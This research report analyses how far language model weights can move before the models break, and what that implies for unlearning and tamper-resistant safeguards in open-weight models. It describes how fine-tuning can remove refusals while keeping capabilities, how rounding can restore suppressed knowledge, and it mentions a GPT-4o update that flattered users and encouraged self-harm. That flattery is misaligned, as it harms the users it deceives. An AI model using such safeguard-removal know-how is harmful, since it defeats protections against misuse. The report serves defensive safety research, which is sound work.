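# What tolerance to large weight changes implies for unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards

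## What are weight changes, unlearning and tamper resistance?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. Some developers publish these weights. Anyone who downloads them can change them, and so change the protections the developer trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, safety fine-tuning trains the model to refuse, and tamper-resistance training tries to make either protection survive later changes to the weights. Models often keep working after large weight changes, and it is not obvious whether that tolerance helps the people who build safeguards or the people who remove them.

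### Weights, loss and training

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers in that computation. Large models have billions of them. In this report, d is the number of weights and θ is the full list of them.

The loss is a penalty for bad predictions, and it is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. For a fixed body of text, the loss depends only on θ, so it can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss there. Training moves the model downhill. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on fresh text. Each repetition is a step, and the learning rate sets how far a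 step goes.

Developers first pretrain a model in this way on trillions of tokens, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen dataset, starting from the model's existing weights. It costs much less than pretraining, so it is used both by developers to add safeguards and by attackers to remove them.

### The size of a weight change

Any change to the weights adds a list of d numbers, δ, to θ. The usual measure of the change's size is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This length is also the weight distance between the old model and the new one.

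The simplest change to study is random noise. Suppose a researcher draws each entry of δ independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The square of each entry is σ² on average, so the d squares add up to about σ²d, and the length of δ is about σ√d. This approximation is very accurate in high dimensions. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves for σ = 1 that the average length differs from √d by at most 1/√d, and that the variance of the length is at most 2 for any d. In Wegner's simulation with a million dimensions, where √d is 1000, 100 random vectors had an average length of 1000.03.

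For a model with seven billion weights, √d is about 83,700. Noise with σ = 0.01 therefore has a length of about 837, and by Wegner's bound the standard deviation of that length is at most about 0.014. Two independent draws of noise point in different directions but have practically the same length. The length grows with √d, so the same σ gives a length of about 2,650 in a model with 70 billion weights.

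Fine-tuning usually moves a model much less than that. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports the distance between pretrained and fine-tuned weights for two small open models, counting only the large weight matrices. The squared distances were 368.7 for BLOOM-560m and 94.5 for Pythia-2.8b, so the distances were about 19 and 10, no more than 8% of the length of the pretrained weights. Noise with σ = 0.01 would have a length of roughly 200 on the first model and 500 on the second. Fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant can therefore move the weights a much shorter distance than noise does, and length alone is a poor guide to what a change does because direction also matters.

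### Safety fine-tuning and unlearning

A freshly pretrained model will continue a dangerous request much as it continues any other text. In safety fine-tuning, developers train it to refuse such requests. Common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people rated highly, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods change how the model tends to respond to a request, but neither is designed to remove the knowledge it would need to answer.

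Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, or the data it came from. In the strict definition, a developer has trained a model on a dataset and must delete part of that dataset, called the forget set. The rest is the retain set. The standard of success is the model the developer would have got by training from scratch on the retain set alone. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes this retraining as the natural baseline but notes that it often takes too much compute, so an unlearning algorithm tries to end up close to the retrained model with less.

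Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and "close" has to describe distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, and approximate if a chosen measure of the distance between the two distributions stays below a set tolerance. One popular version, from the mathematics of privacy, requires that, for any set of possible outcomes, the probability under one procedure is at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus a small δ (here a probability, not a weight change). When ε and δ are both tiny, an observer who examines the model can hardly tell whether it was ever trained on the forget set.

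Little of the work on dangerous knowledge meets this definition, and Yoon and colleagues think it should be called something else. Their main example is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, and guessing scores about 25%. A method passes if it lowers the model's score towards that level while preserving its other abilities. Yoon and colleagues argue that this measures the suppression of a capability, because the method doesn't have to remove a precisely defined part of the training data and the result isn't compared with a retrained model. They also describe a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, and then has to unlearn it. If the model now fails on exactly those problems but still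 solves other hard ones that a retrained model could not, the data still influences it.

The broader usage has persisted anyway, and most studies of whether unlearning lasts rely on WMDP. But the complaint matters for durability, because a model that has only stopped producing some piece of knowledge may still hold most of it, while a model never trained on it has to learn it from scratch.

Damaging a model's general abilities can also lower its WMDP score, so evaluators combine that score with a measure of usefulness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes the drop in accuracy on the biology questions, subtracts the drop in a weighted average of three general tests, and divides by the drop that would bring the model down to guessing. A score of 1 means ideal unlearning and 0 means the original model. The original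 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. Representation rerouting reduced this to 26% with hardly any loss elsewhere and scored 0.96. Gradient difference reduced it to 25% but scored only 0.17, because the model's rating in open conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.13. These figures are from before any attempt to restore the knowledge.

### Why public weights change the problem

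A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why little of this works for open-weight models. Users can switch off an external filter, nobody can monitor use centrally, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report was downloaded over three million times a month.

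The remaining protections are inside the weights, which the user can access. Che and colleagues use the term tampering for any modification of a model's weights or of its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive changes to the weights by someone who holds them. That person need not be malicious, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals.

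Testing only the released version of a model therefore misses much of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers of earlier open models reported how often the released version refuses, even though a determined attacker would fine-tune it first. They did that fine-tuning themselves on gpt-oss before its release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so.

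### The attacker's budget

Researchers do not expect a safeguard to hold against unlimited effort. Their studies of tamper resistance exclude attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, because those attackers have no need to break the safeguards on an existing one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker with full access to the weights and limited compute, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. Wallace and colleagues assume a much more capable attacker, with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialised data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for compute.

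*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines resistance in terms of the attacker's budget. The defender sets a maximum acceptable level of harmfulness. Resistance is strong if no amount of harmful fine-tuning takes the model past that level, and weak if fine-tuning can do so but needs more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, only weak resistance is possible, and the practical aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to remove the safeguards.

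It is hard to tell how expensive an attack is from the number of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether difficulty finding suitable training data would slow attackers down. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning budget "is controlled entirely by the attacker", so showing that a defence holds for 500 steps doesn't show whether it holds for 5,000. How much resistance is enough also depends on who is fine-tuning the model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish accidental misuse, where slowing down further training may be worth a lot, from motivated attackers, who will look for a way round whatever slows them.

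### Two regions of weight space

These definitions can be related using three sets of weight settings. The capability region, C, contains the settings that leave the model useful, and the safeguard region, S, contains those at which the safeguard still holds. The third set, B, contains the settings around the released model that an attacker can reach on a given budget. The safeguard survives that budget if every setting in B that keeps the model useful also keeps the safeguard, or B ∩ C ⊆ S. This is a framing and not a finding, since no experiment could map these regions across billions of weights.

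Working definitions in the field are close to this. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for testing open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count a model as successfully tampered with only if its safeguards weaken while its general capabilities largely survive. A model that complies with every request but can no longer do anything well is not much of a threat. The released model must also be useful. Otherwise, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, a developer could trivially get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

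Where the capability region ends is partly a matter of choice. Hossain and colleagues allowed attacks to lower a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by up to 10%. When they allowed 20%, the worst harmfulness they could produce rose further. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss and may move the weights far in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the set within reach need not be a ball around the released model. Because the condition covers *every* setting within reach, one successful attack refutes it, while failed attacks, however many and varied, only make it more plausible.

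A model that tolerates larger weight changes has a larger capability region. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes wide basins around trained models within which scores hardly change. An attacker can therefore reach more weight settings at which the model is still useful, and the safeguard has to hold at all of them. The defender also has more working models to choose from, and some of them may lie deeper inside the safeguard region than the one ordinary training produced.

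A toy example with invented numbers shows that either effect can outweigh the other. A model has a single weight, which an attacker can move by up to 3 in either direction. At first the model is useful only when the weight is between −2 and 2. Greater tolerance then widens this range to between −10 and 10.

The same gain in tolerance can weaken or strengthen a safeguard, depending on how the safeguard region overlaps with the capability region. Suppose the safeguard holds between −2 and 2. Before the widening it cannot fail, because any move that breaks it also breaks the model. Afterwards it fails wherever the defender puts the weight, because the attacker can always leave a range only 4 wide and still have a working model. Suppose instead that the safeguard holds between 0 and 8. Before the widening, the defender has to release a weight between 0 and 2, and the attacker can always reach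 a useful model just below 0. Afterwards the defender can release the model at 4, and the safeguard holds everywhere the attacker can reach, from 1 to 7.

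## How large a change to its weights can a model survive?

In the toy example, the model stopped working once its one weight left a fixed range. Real models have no single limit like that, because how far their weights can move before they stop working depends on which weights change and in what pattern. Experiments with random noise, deleted layers and rescaled weights have found very different limits.

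### Random noise

Chen and colleagues measured the basins around three open chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. They moved each model in small steps along a random direction in weight space and tested it at each step on four benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, GSM8K tests school maths, HumanEval tests short programming tasks, and AdvBench tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. They scored each answer as either right or wrong or, for AdvBench, either safe or unsafe.

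In all three models, the scores hardly changed as σ first increased, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1.00 up to σ = 0.001, and the maths and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to σ = 0.0015. The coding score shows the effect of larger changes. The lengths in the table assume seven billion weights.

| σ | Length of the change | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
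| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues put the edge of the basin at σ = 0.003. The model is still useful there, but it has already lost 8 points on coding, so the basin isn't perfectly flat. At twice that distance, the model can't solve any programming tasks.

Some abilities survive larger weight changes than others. In Llama and Qwen, coding fails at smaller changes than general knowledge does, while safety withstands about as much change as general knowledge. In the Mistral model, safety fails at much smaller changes than general knowledge does. Random noise alone can therefore move that model to weights where it keeps its capabilities but loses its safeguards.

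Larger models also have wider basins. Chen and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The smallest had no recognisable flat region, and the largest had a basin nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. If that width is in units of σ, as on their plots, the largest model's basin is about four times as wide when measured by the length of the weight change, because that length also grows with √d.

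Researchers can estimate the share of directions with a given property from a few random ones, much as a pollster estimates a share of the vote from a sample of voters. The number of dimensions, here seven billion, doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimate. Chen and colleagues did this for the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, using the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the score unchanged at σ = 0.01, and over 65% at σ = 0.02.

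These two figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The same model can't write a working program at σ = 0.006, and along the one direction with reported raw scores, the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001. The description of the test also mentions noise up to 0.003, not 0.01. The experiments may have measured noise on different scales, or the model may keep refusing long after it has stopped being useful.

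A refusal benchmark could also give a good score to a broken model. A judge that checks for harmful content would pass nonsense as safe, but one that checks for refusal phrases would fail it. Chen and colleagues describe their judge as an oracle that returns 0 or 1, which fits either kind. Their plots don't resolve this because they rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes a small drop look like a total collapse.

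They asked Qwen2.5-7B, and nine copies of it with noise of σ = 0.01, for a strategy to hack a government database. All ten refused, and the printed refusals are in fluent English. This is direct evidence that the noisy copies weren't producing nonsense, but it comes from only one prompt. The 90% figure would be more informative alongside a coding or knowledge score for the same noisy copies.

Part of the flatness comes from how benchmarks are scored. A model that always outputs its most probable token gives the same answer whether that token has a probability of 0.9 or 0.6, so its predictions can get worse while its task score stays flat. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on probabilities, its curve was smooth. They also report that under increasing noise, the loss of a small GPT-2-style model with 127 million weights rose from 3.05 to 3.07 at σ = 0.005, 3.13 at 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02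 and 7.41 at 0.035.

Scoring is only part of the explanation, though. The nine noisy copies worded their refusals differently from the original model, so the noise had changed which tokens ranked highest without changing the meaning. Smaller networks can also lose accuracy steadily even when each answer is scored as simply right or wrong. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added noise to ResNet-18, an image classifier, in proportion to the size of its weights, so their σ isn't comparable with that of Chen and colleagues. Accuracy was 79% without noise, 77% at σ = 0.02, 72% at 0.03, 56% at 0.05 and 47% at 0.07. This decline fits the finding that wide basins appear only as models grow, although ResNet-18 also differs from a language model in design and task.

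### Do better models lie nearby?

Noise sometimes improves a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, defined solution density as the probability that a random change raises a model's score by at least a chosen margin m:

density(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the score on a task, and each entry of ε is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.001. If 30 out of 1,000 noisy copies score at least five points higher than the original, the density at that margin is about 0.03.

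In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. Most of the improved copies were specialists, so a copy that did better at maths might do worse at chemistry. This specialisation also increased with size.

This is compatible with the flat maths scores that Chen and colleagues found at even larger values of σ. They plotted a single random direction for each model, whereas Gan and Isola drew 1,000 and counted the ones that helped. A typical direction can leave a score unchanged even if a sizeable minority raise it. Gan and Isola also point out that pretraining averages over many tasks, so the overall loss can be flat where the scores on individual tasks vary.

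The finding led to a training method that uses no gradients. It makes thousands of noisy copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and takes a majority vote among their answers. With equal computation for training, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, though it has to run 50 models for every question. Some of the gain came only from better formatting. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model reached 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had got right but answered in a format the marking program rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

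Gan and Isola took all this as evidence of a "thicket" of expert models packed around the original weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then got most of them without changing the weights. Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each of these scores, using the same random numbers for every question. They made many such variants, selected the best and had them vote, as Gan and Isola had done with noisy copies.

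This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on 500 competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of copies, and 80.7% with five times as many. In a larger comparison with equal numbers of copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Randomly sampling answers from the original model and taking a vote, with no selection, reached 77.7% on the maths problems. So most of the gain seems to come from generating varied answers and combining them well. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that expert models exist near the original weights, and their language experiments only went up to models with seven billion weights.

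To test how closely weight noise resembles a simple shift in the output scores, they used a linear approximation to predict which of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's token choices the noise would change. It reproduced 89.7% of the changes at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score collapsed over about the same range. These are different models, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that noise is harmless while it only shifts the output scores slightly, and ruins the model once its effects in different layers start to compound.

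In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, a third group, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), offers an explanation that is partly compatible with the thicket. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal activations for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains small add-on matrices, reached 74.5% with roughly a hundred times as many trainable parameters. They conclude that the base model already had the ability and needed only a shift in the right direction, and they think random noise can sometimes produce such a shift.

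On either explanation, a low score can understate what a model is able to do, and that includes a low WMDP score after unlearning.

### Deleting, repeating and averaging

Language models also tolerate much cruder changes. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass their activations through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the activations it receives and adds the result to them, so x becomes x + f(x). Deleting a layer removes f(x), but x still reaches the next layer. Setting the layer's output weights to zero has the same effect, so a deletion is also a weight change, and potentially a large one. If the squared length of a model's weights is spread equally over 36 layers, setting every weight in one layer to zero moves the model by a sixth of its total length, compared with at most 8% for the two fine-tuned models described earlier.

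Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were more robust. An earlier experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other single layer hardly increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

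The damage from removing a layer depends heavily on which layer it is. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that GPT-2-Medium lost 1.6% of its average accuracy without layer 5 and 18.0% without layer 0, the first layer. Without layer 0, it also got nothing right on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing more layers does more damage, though Qwen3-8B still kept 80.7% of its average accuracy over four tasks without five of its 36 layers. These figures don't show the flat performance that Chen and colleagues found with small amounts of noise.

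Repeating layers can be harmless too. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model scored about as well with some of its layers duplicated, before any further training. According to *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice even raised its accuracy on part of a difficult knowledge test, though that was one model on one benchmark.

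Neighbouring layers in the middle of a transformer seem to do similar work, which would explain much of the model's tolerance to large weight changes. *SHARP* (2025) reports replacing the feed-forward part of one layer (which processes each token separately) with that of an adjacent layer. Most replacements didn't increase perplexity much, except in the first and last layers. The layers' outputs were similar but their weights were not, so two sets of weights can be far apart and still do nearly the same job.

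Pruning removes individual weights from throughout the network. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) set 60% of the weights to zero in two models with about 175 billion weights each, and perplexity hardly rose. Their method adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, so the result doesn't show that a model would survive losing any 60% of its weights. Models also often tolerate having their weights rounded to fewer digits, although rounding can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

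Merging combines several models by averaging their weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model Soups*, fine-tuned the same pretrained image model many times with different training settings and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single model, so fine-tuning from the same starting weights can produce models with different weights whose average also works well.

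Dufour and colleagues also averaged 50 noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The averaged model scored 62.0% on the maths problems and 87.6% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% and 87.5% for the original. This is much weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks, because independent noise mostly cancels when averaged. The average of 50 copies is only about a seventh (1/√50) as far from the original as each copy is.

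### When one weight is enough

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception to this tolerance. Setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero can destroy the model's ability to generate text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard tasks fell to the level of guessing. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than the critical one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

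A model can tolerate noise and still depend on such super weights. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 84, but it changes each weight by only about 0.001, so a super weight keeps nearly all of its value. Setting a super weight to zero moves the model only by the size of that weight, which is usually far less than 84, but does far more damage. Yu and colleagues found super weights in early layers, where each one produces an extremely large activation that persists through the rest of the network.

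Pruning studies can miss this fragility because good pruning methods remove weights selectively. A model that survives the removal of 60% of its weights may still need particular small groups of weights.

### Distant weights, same function

A model's weights can change by a large amount without affecting its outputs. For example, a network with two weights that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 multiplies it by 6 overall. Changing the weights to 2000 and 0.003 moves them a Euclidean distance of about 1998, but the network still multiplies by 6. Changing only the 3 to 0 in the original network moves the weights a distance of just 3, but makes every output zero.

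The rescaled network does react differently to further changes. Adding 0.01 to the second weight makes the original network multiply its input by 2 × 3.01 = 6.02, but it makes the rescaled network multiply it by 2000 × 0.013 = 26. The rescaling moved the network from a flat part of the loss landscape to a sharp one without changing the function it computes.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this point about real networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, which challenged many researchers' view that flat minima explain why trained networks do well on new data. ReLU units pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. By several common definitions of sharpness, this rescaling can make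 any flat minimum arbitrarily sharp. Weight distance and flatness, measured in the raw weights, can thus change without any change in what the network computes.

Language models have similar symmetries. The attention part of a transformer computes how much to use each earlier token by multiplying "query" vectors with "key" vectors. In the standard design, doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every product the same. Swapping two units in the feed-forward part, along with all their connections, also leaves the model's output unchanged.

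Chen and colleagues suggest that symmetries like these, particularly rotations of the queries and keys, may help to explain why basins are so wide, since many equivalent versions of a model might lie close together. They leave the idea to future work, and a rough count makes it doubtful as the main explanation. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, each using vectors of 128 numbers, has about 8.3 million independent rotations of this kind. That is roughly 0.1% of the model's seven billion dimensions, so nearly all of a random change lies in directions that these rotations don't account for.

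Researchers can guard against the rescaling problem by measuring noise relative to the size of the weights, as Jacobson and colleagues did. Raising both weights by 1% turns 6 into about 6.12 in the original network and the rescaled one. Without that correction, the same σ can be mild for one model and severe for another. This may partly explain why the small GPT-2-style model was hardly affected at σ = 0.01, while Qwen2.5-7B could no longer write code at σ = 0.006.

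Weight distance doesn't reliably predict whether a model will still work, even when nobody has rescaled it on purpose. Chen and colleagues wrote that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, whose radius they put at 251. But one of the published models they measured, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lies 359 from its starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself lies 1,821 from Qwen2.5-7B, more than three times the distance at which random noise reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. These models all still work after moving in directions set by training. When Chen and colleagues instead chose directions to do as much damage as possible, a very short move ruined a model.

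## Why can a model survive random changes and fail under chosen ones?

The noise experiments measured only average-case tolerance, which is how well a model keeps working when its weights move in a random direction. Worst-case tolerance is how well it keeps working when someone chooses the direction that does the most damage. A model can have high average-case tolerance and almost no worst-case tolerance, and we can show why with a few lines of algebra.

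### A loss with a few steep directions

Close to a trained model, a Taylor expansion gives a good approximation of the loss. For a small weight change δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight. H is the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives showing how those slopes change as the weights move. Training leaves the model near a minimum of the loss, where g is close to zero, so the last term determines how a small change affects the loss. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) uses the same expansion to compare sharpness in the worst direction and in an average one.

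The Hessian has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the loss curves independently along each one. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature along eigenvector i. If a change moves the model by δᵢ along each eigenvector i, the loss rises by half the sum of all the λᵢδᵢ².

A random step of length r favours none of the directions, so each gets an average of r²/d of the squared length. The average rise in loss is therefore

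r² · tr(H) / (2d)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The worst step of the same length goes entirely in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, and raises the loss by

r² · λmax / 2

Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss has curvature 1 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others, so the trace is 100. A step of length 10 changes a typical weight by about 0.01. In a random direction, this step raises the loss by 100 × 100 / 2,000,000 = 0.005, too little to notice. Along one of the 100 steep directions, it raises the loss by 100 × 1 / 2 = 50. (The quadratic approximation would break down long before that, since a language model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 11.5.) A step of length 0.1 along a steep direction raises the loss as much as a random step of length 10.

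Sampling more random steps won't reveal the danger. In this example, fewer than one random step in ten million would raise the loss by even twice the average. So even if an estimate like the one for Qwen2.5-7B is correct, and over 90% of directions leave a model's safety score unchanged, we can't infer from it what the directions an attacker would use will do.

The gap between random and worst-case steps also depends on the number of weights. With ten million weights and the same 100 steep directions, a random step of length 10 raises the loss by only 0.0005, but the worst step still raises it by 50. Adding flat directions makes a model seem more robust to random noise of a given length without making it harder to attack.

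This dilution disappears if we fix σ instead of the length. Since r² is about σ²d, the average rise becomes σ² · tr(H) / 2, which doesn't depend on the number of flat directions. Larger Qwen2.5 models tolerate a larger σ, so dilution doesn't explain their wider basins. Perhaps they have a smaller trace or a bigger gap between the most probable token and the next one.

### The curvature of real models

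Real networks have a few steep directions among many nearly flat ones. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports this for an image classifier with 28 million weights. Most eigenvalues of the classifier's Hessian are close to zero, and a few are much larger. The paper's explanation is that the 28 million weights had only 50,000 training images to fit. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so that explanation may not apply to them.

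Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spread of Hessian eigenvalues in language models, including OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. That model's Hessian would have more than 10²² entries, too many to write down, so they worked from a series of calculations of how the gradient changes when the weights move slightly along a given direction. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, isolated outlier eigenvalues showed up clearly only when the movement was neither too small nor too large.

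The 120-billion-weight model also had very large negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along those directions, so the model isn't at a minimum, at least for the encyclopedia text in the test. Granziol and Juarev call the plot only indicative, because they don't know what data OpenAI trained on, and the estimate rests on ten iterations. But negative curvature would matter for the formula above, because the trace adds up positive and negative eigenvalues. Steep rises in some directions and steep falls in others could average out to a small rise.

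They also tested whether each layer's curvature can be treated separately. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, ignoring the interactions between layers gave an error almost as large as the quantity they were estimating. Small changes to several layers may therefore combine to cause damage, and searching one layer at a time could miss them.

### Which abilities does a chosen change destroy?

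Chen, Wei and colleagues, who measured the basins, also plotted scores along the most damaging directions they could find. Along these directions there is no basin, and performance drops steeply almost from the start. The search can only underestimate the danger, because it may have missed a worse direction.

In an earlier experiment, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022, *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*) searched for the weight changes that would do the most harm to a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 85.8% after a change of length 0.2, 67.1% after a change of length 1, and 8.4% after a change of length 1.8, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the classifier on its own task moved the weights farther than that, by 2.85 in a single pass through the data and by almost 20 when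 it trained faster.

An attacker usually has no use for a ruined model, though. Chen, Wei and colleagues also followed three directions set by benign, ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, the last meant to undo the model's safety training. They write in their abstract that adversarial fine-tuning moves in nearly the worst directions and so rapidly degrades the model's capabilities. But in their figure, the safety score collapses along the adversarial direction while the other abilities stay intact.

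This second pattern is the one that matters for misuse, because the model leaves the safeguard region but stays in the capability region. The abstract makes adversarial fine-tuning sound self-defeating, but the figure contradicts this.

The quadratic example can show both patterns if general ability and refusal have separate losses. The 100 directions that are steep for general ability remain, and ten others, also with curvature 1, are steep only for refusal. A random step of length 10 raises the refusal loss by 0.0005. A step of the same length along one of those ten directions raises it by 50 and doesn't affect general ability. The attacker looks for a direction that is steep for the safeguard and flat for everything else, rather than the direction that most damages the model as a whole.

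Real weight changes can be selective too. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied an unlearning method called RMU to Qwen2.5-14B. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activations. It moved the weights a distance of only 26.3, but accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 47.9%, while the MMLU score fell only from 78.8% to 78.2%. Random noise with a length between 202 and 404 hardly changed either score. A more drastic method, which set chosen weights to zero, moved the weights 443 and reduced the WMDP score to 42.9% and the MMLU score to 66.8%.

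For short steps, the quadratic example understates the advantage of choosing a direction. The released model is near a minimum of the loss its developer trained on, but not of the loss an attacker would train on, such as the loss on compliant answers to harmful requests. The gradient g of the attacker's loss isn't zero, so a short step of length r straight down the slope lowers that loss by about r times the length of g. A random step of the same length typically changes the loss by only 1/√d as much, where d is the number of weights, and is just as likely to raise it as to lower it. For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 1/84,000.

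### Why fine-tuning does not behave like noise

Someone who fine-tunes a model to tutor maths isn't looking for a direction that breaks its refusals, and might expect to miss such directions by chance. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this expectation fails in practice, but first proves that it would hold for random steps. The paper measures the loss of safety as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to the desired answers. For this measure, the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights, replaces the Hessian. For a random step of length η in a model with n weights, the average loss is η² · tr(F) / (2n), plus a much smaller correction. This has the same form as the earlier random-step formula, and implies that a fine-tuning step in a random direction would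 hardly affect safety.

Fine-tuning often affects a model's safety. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals. They also cite a pruning study in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

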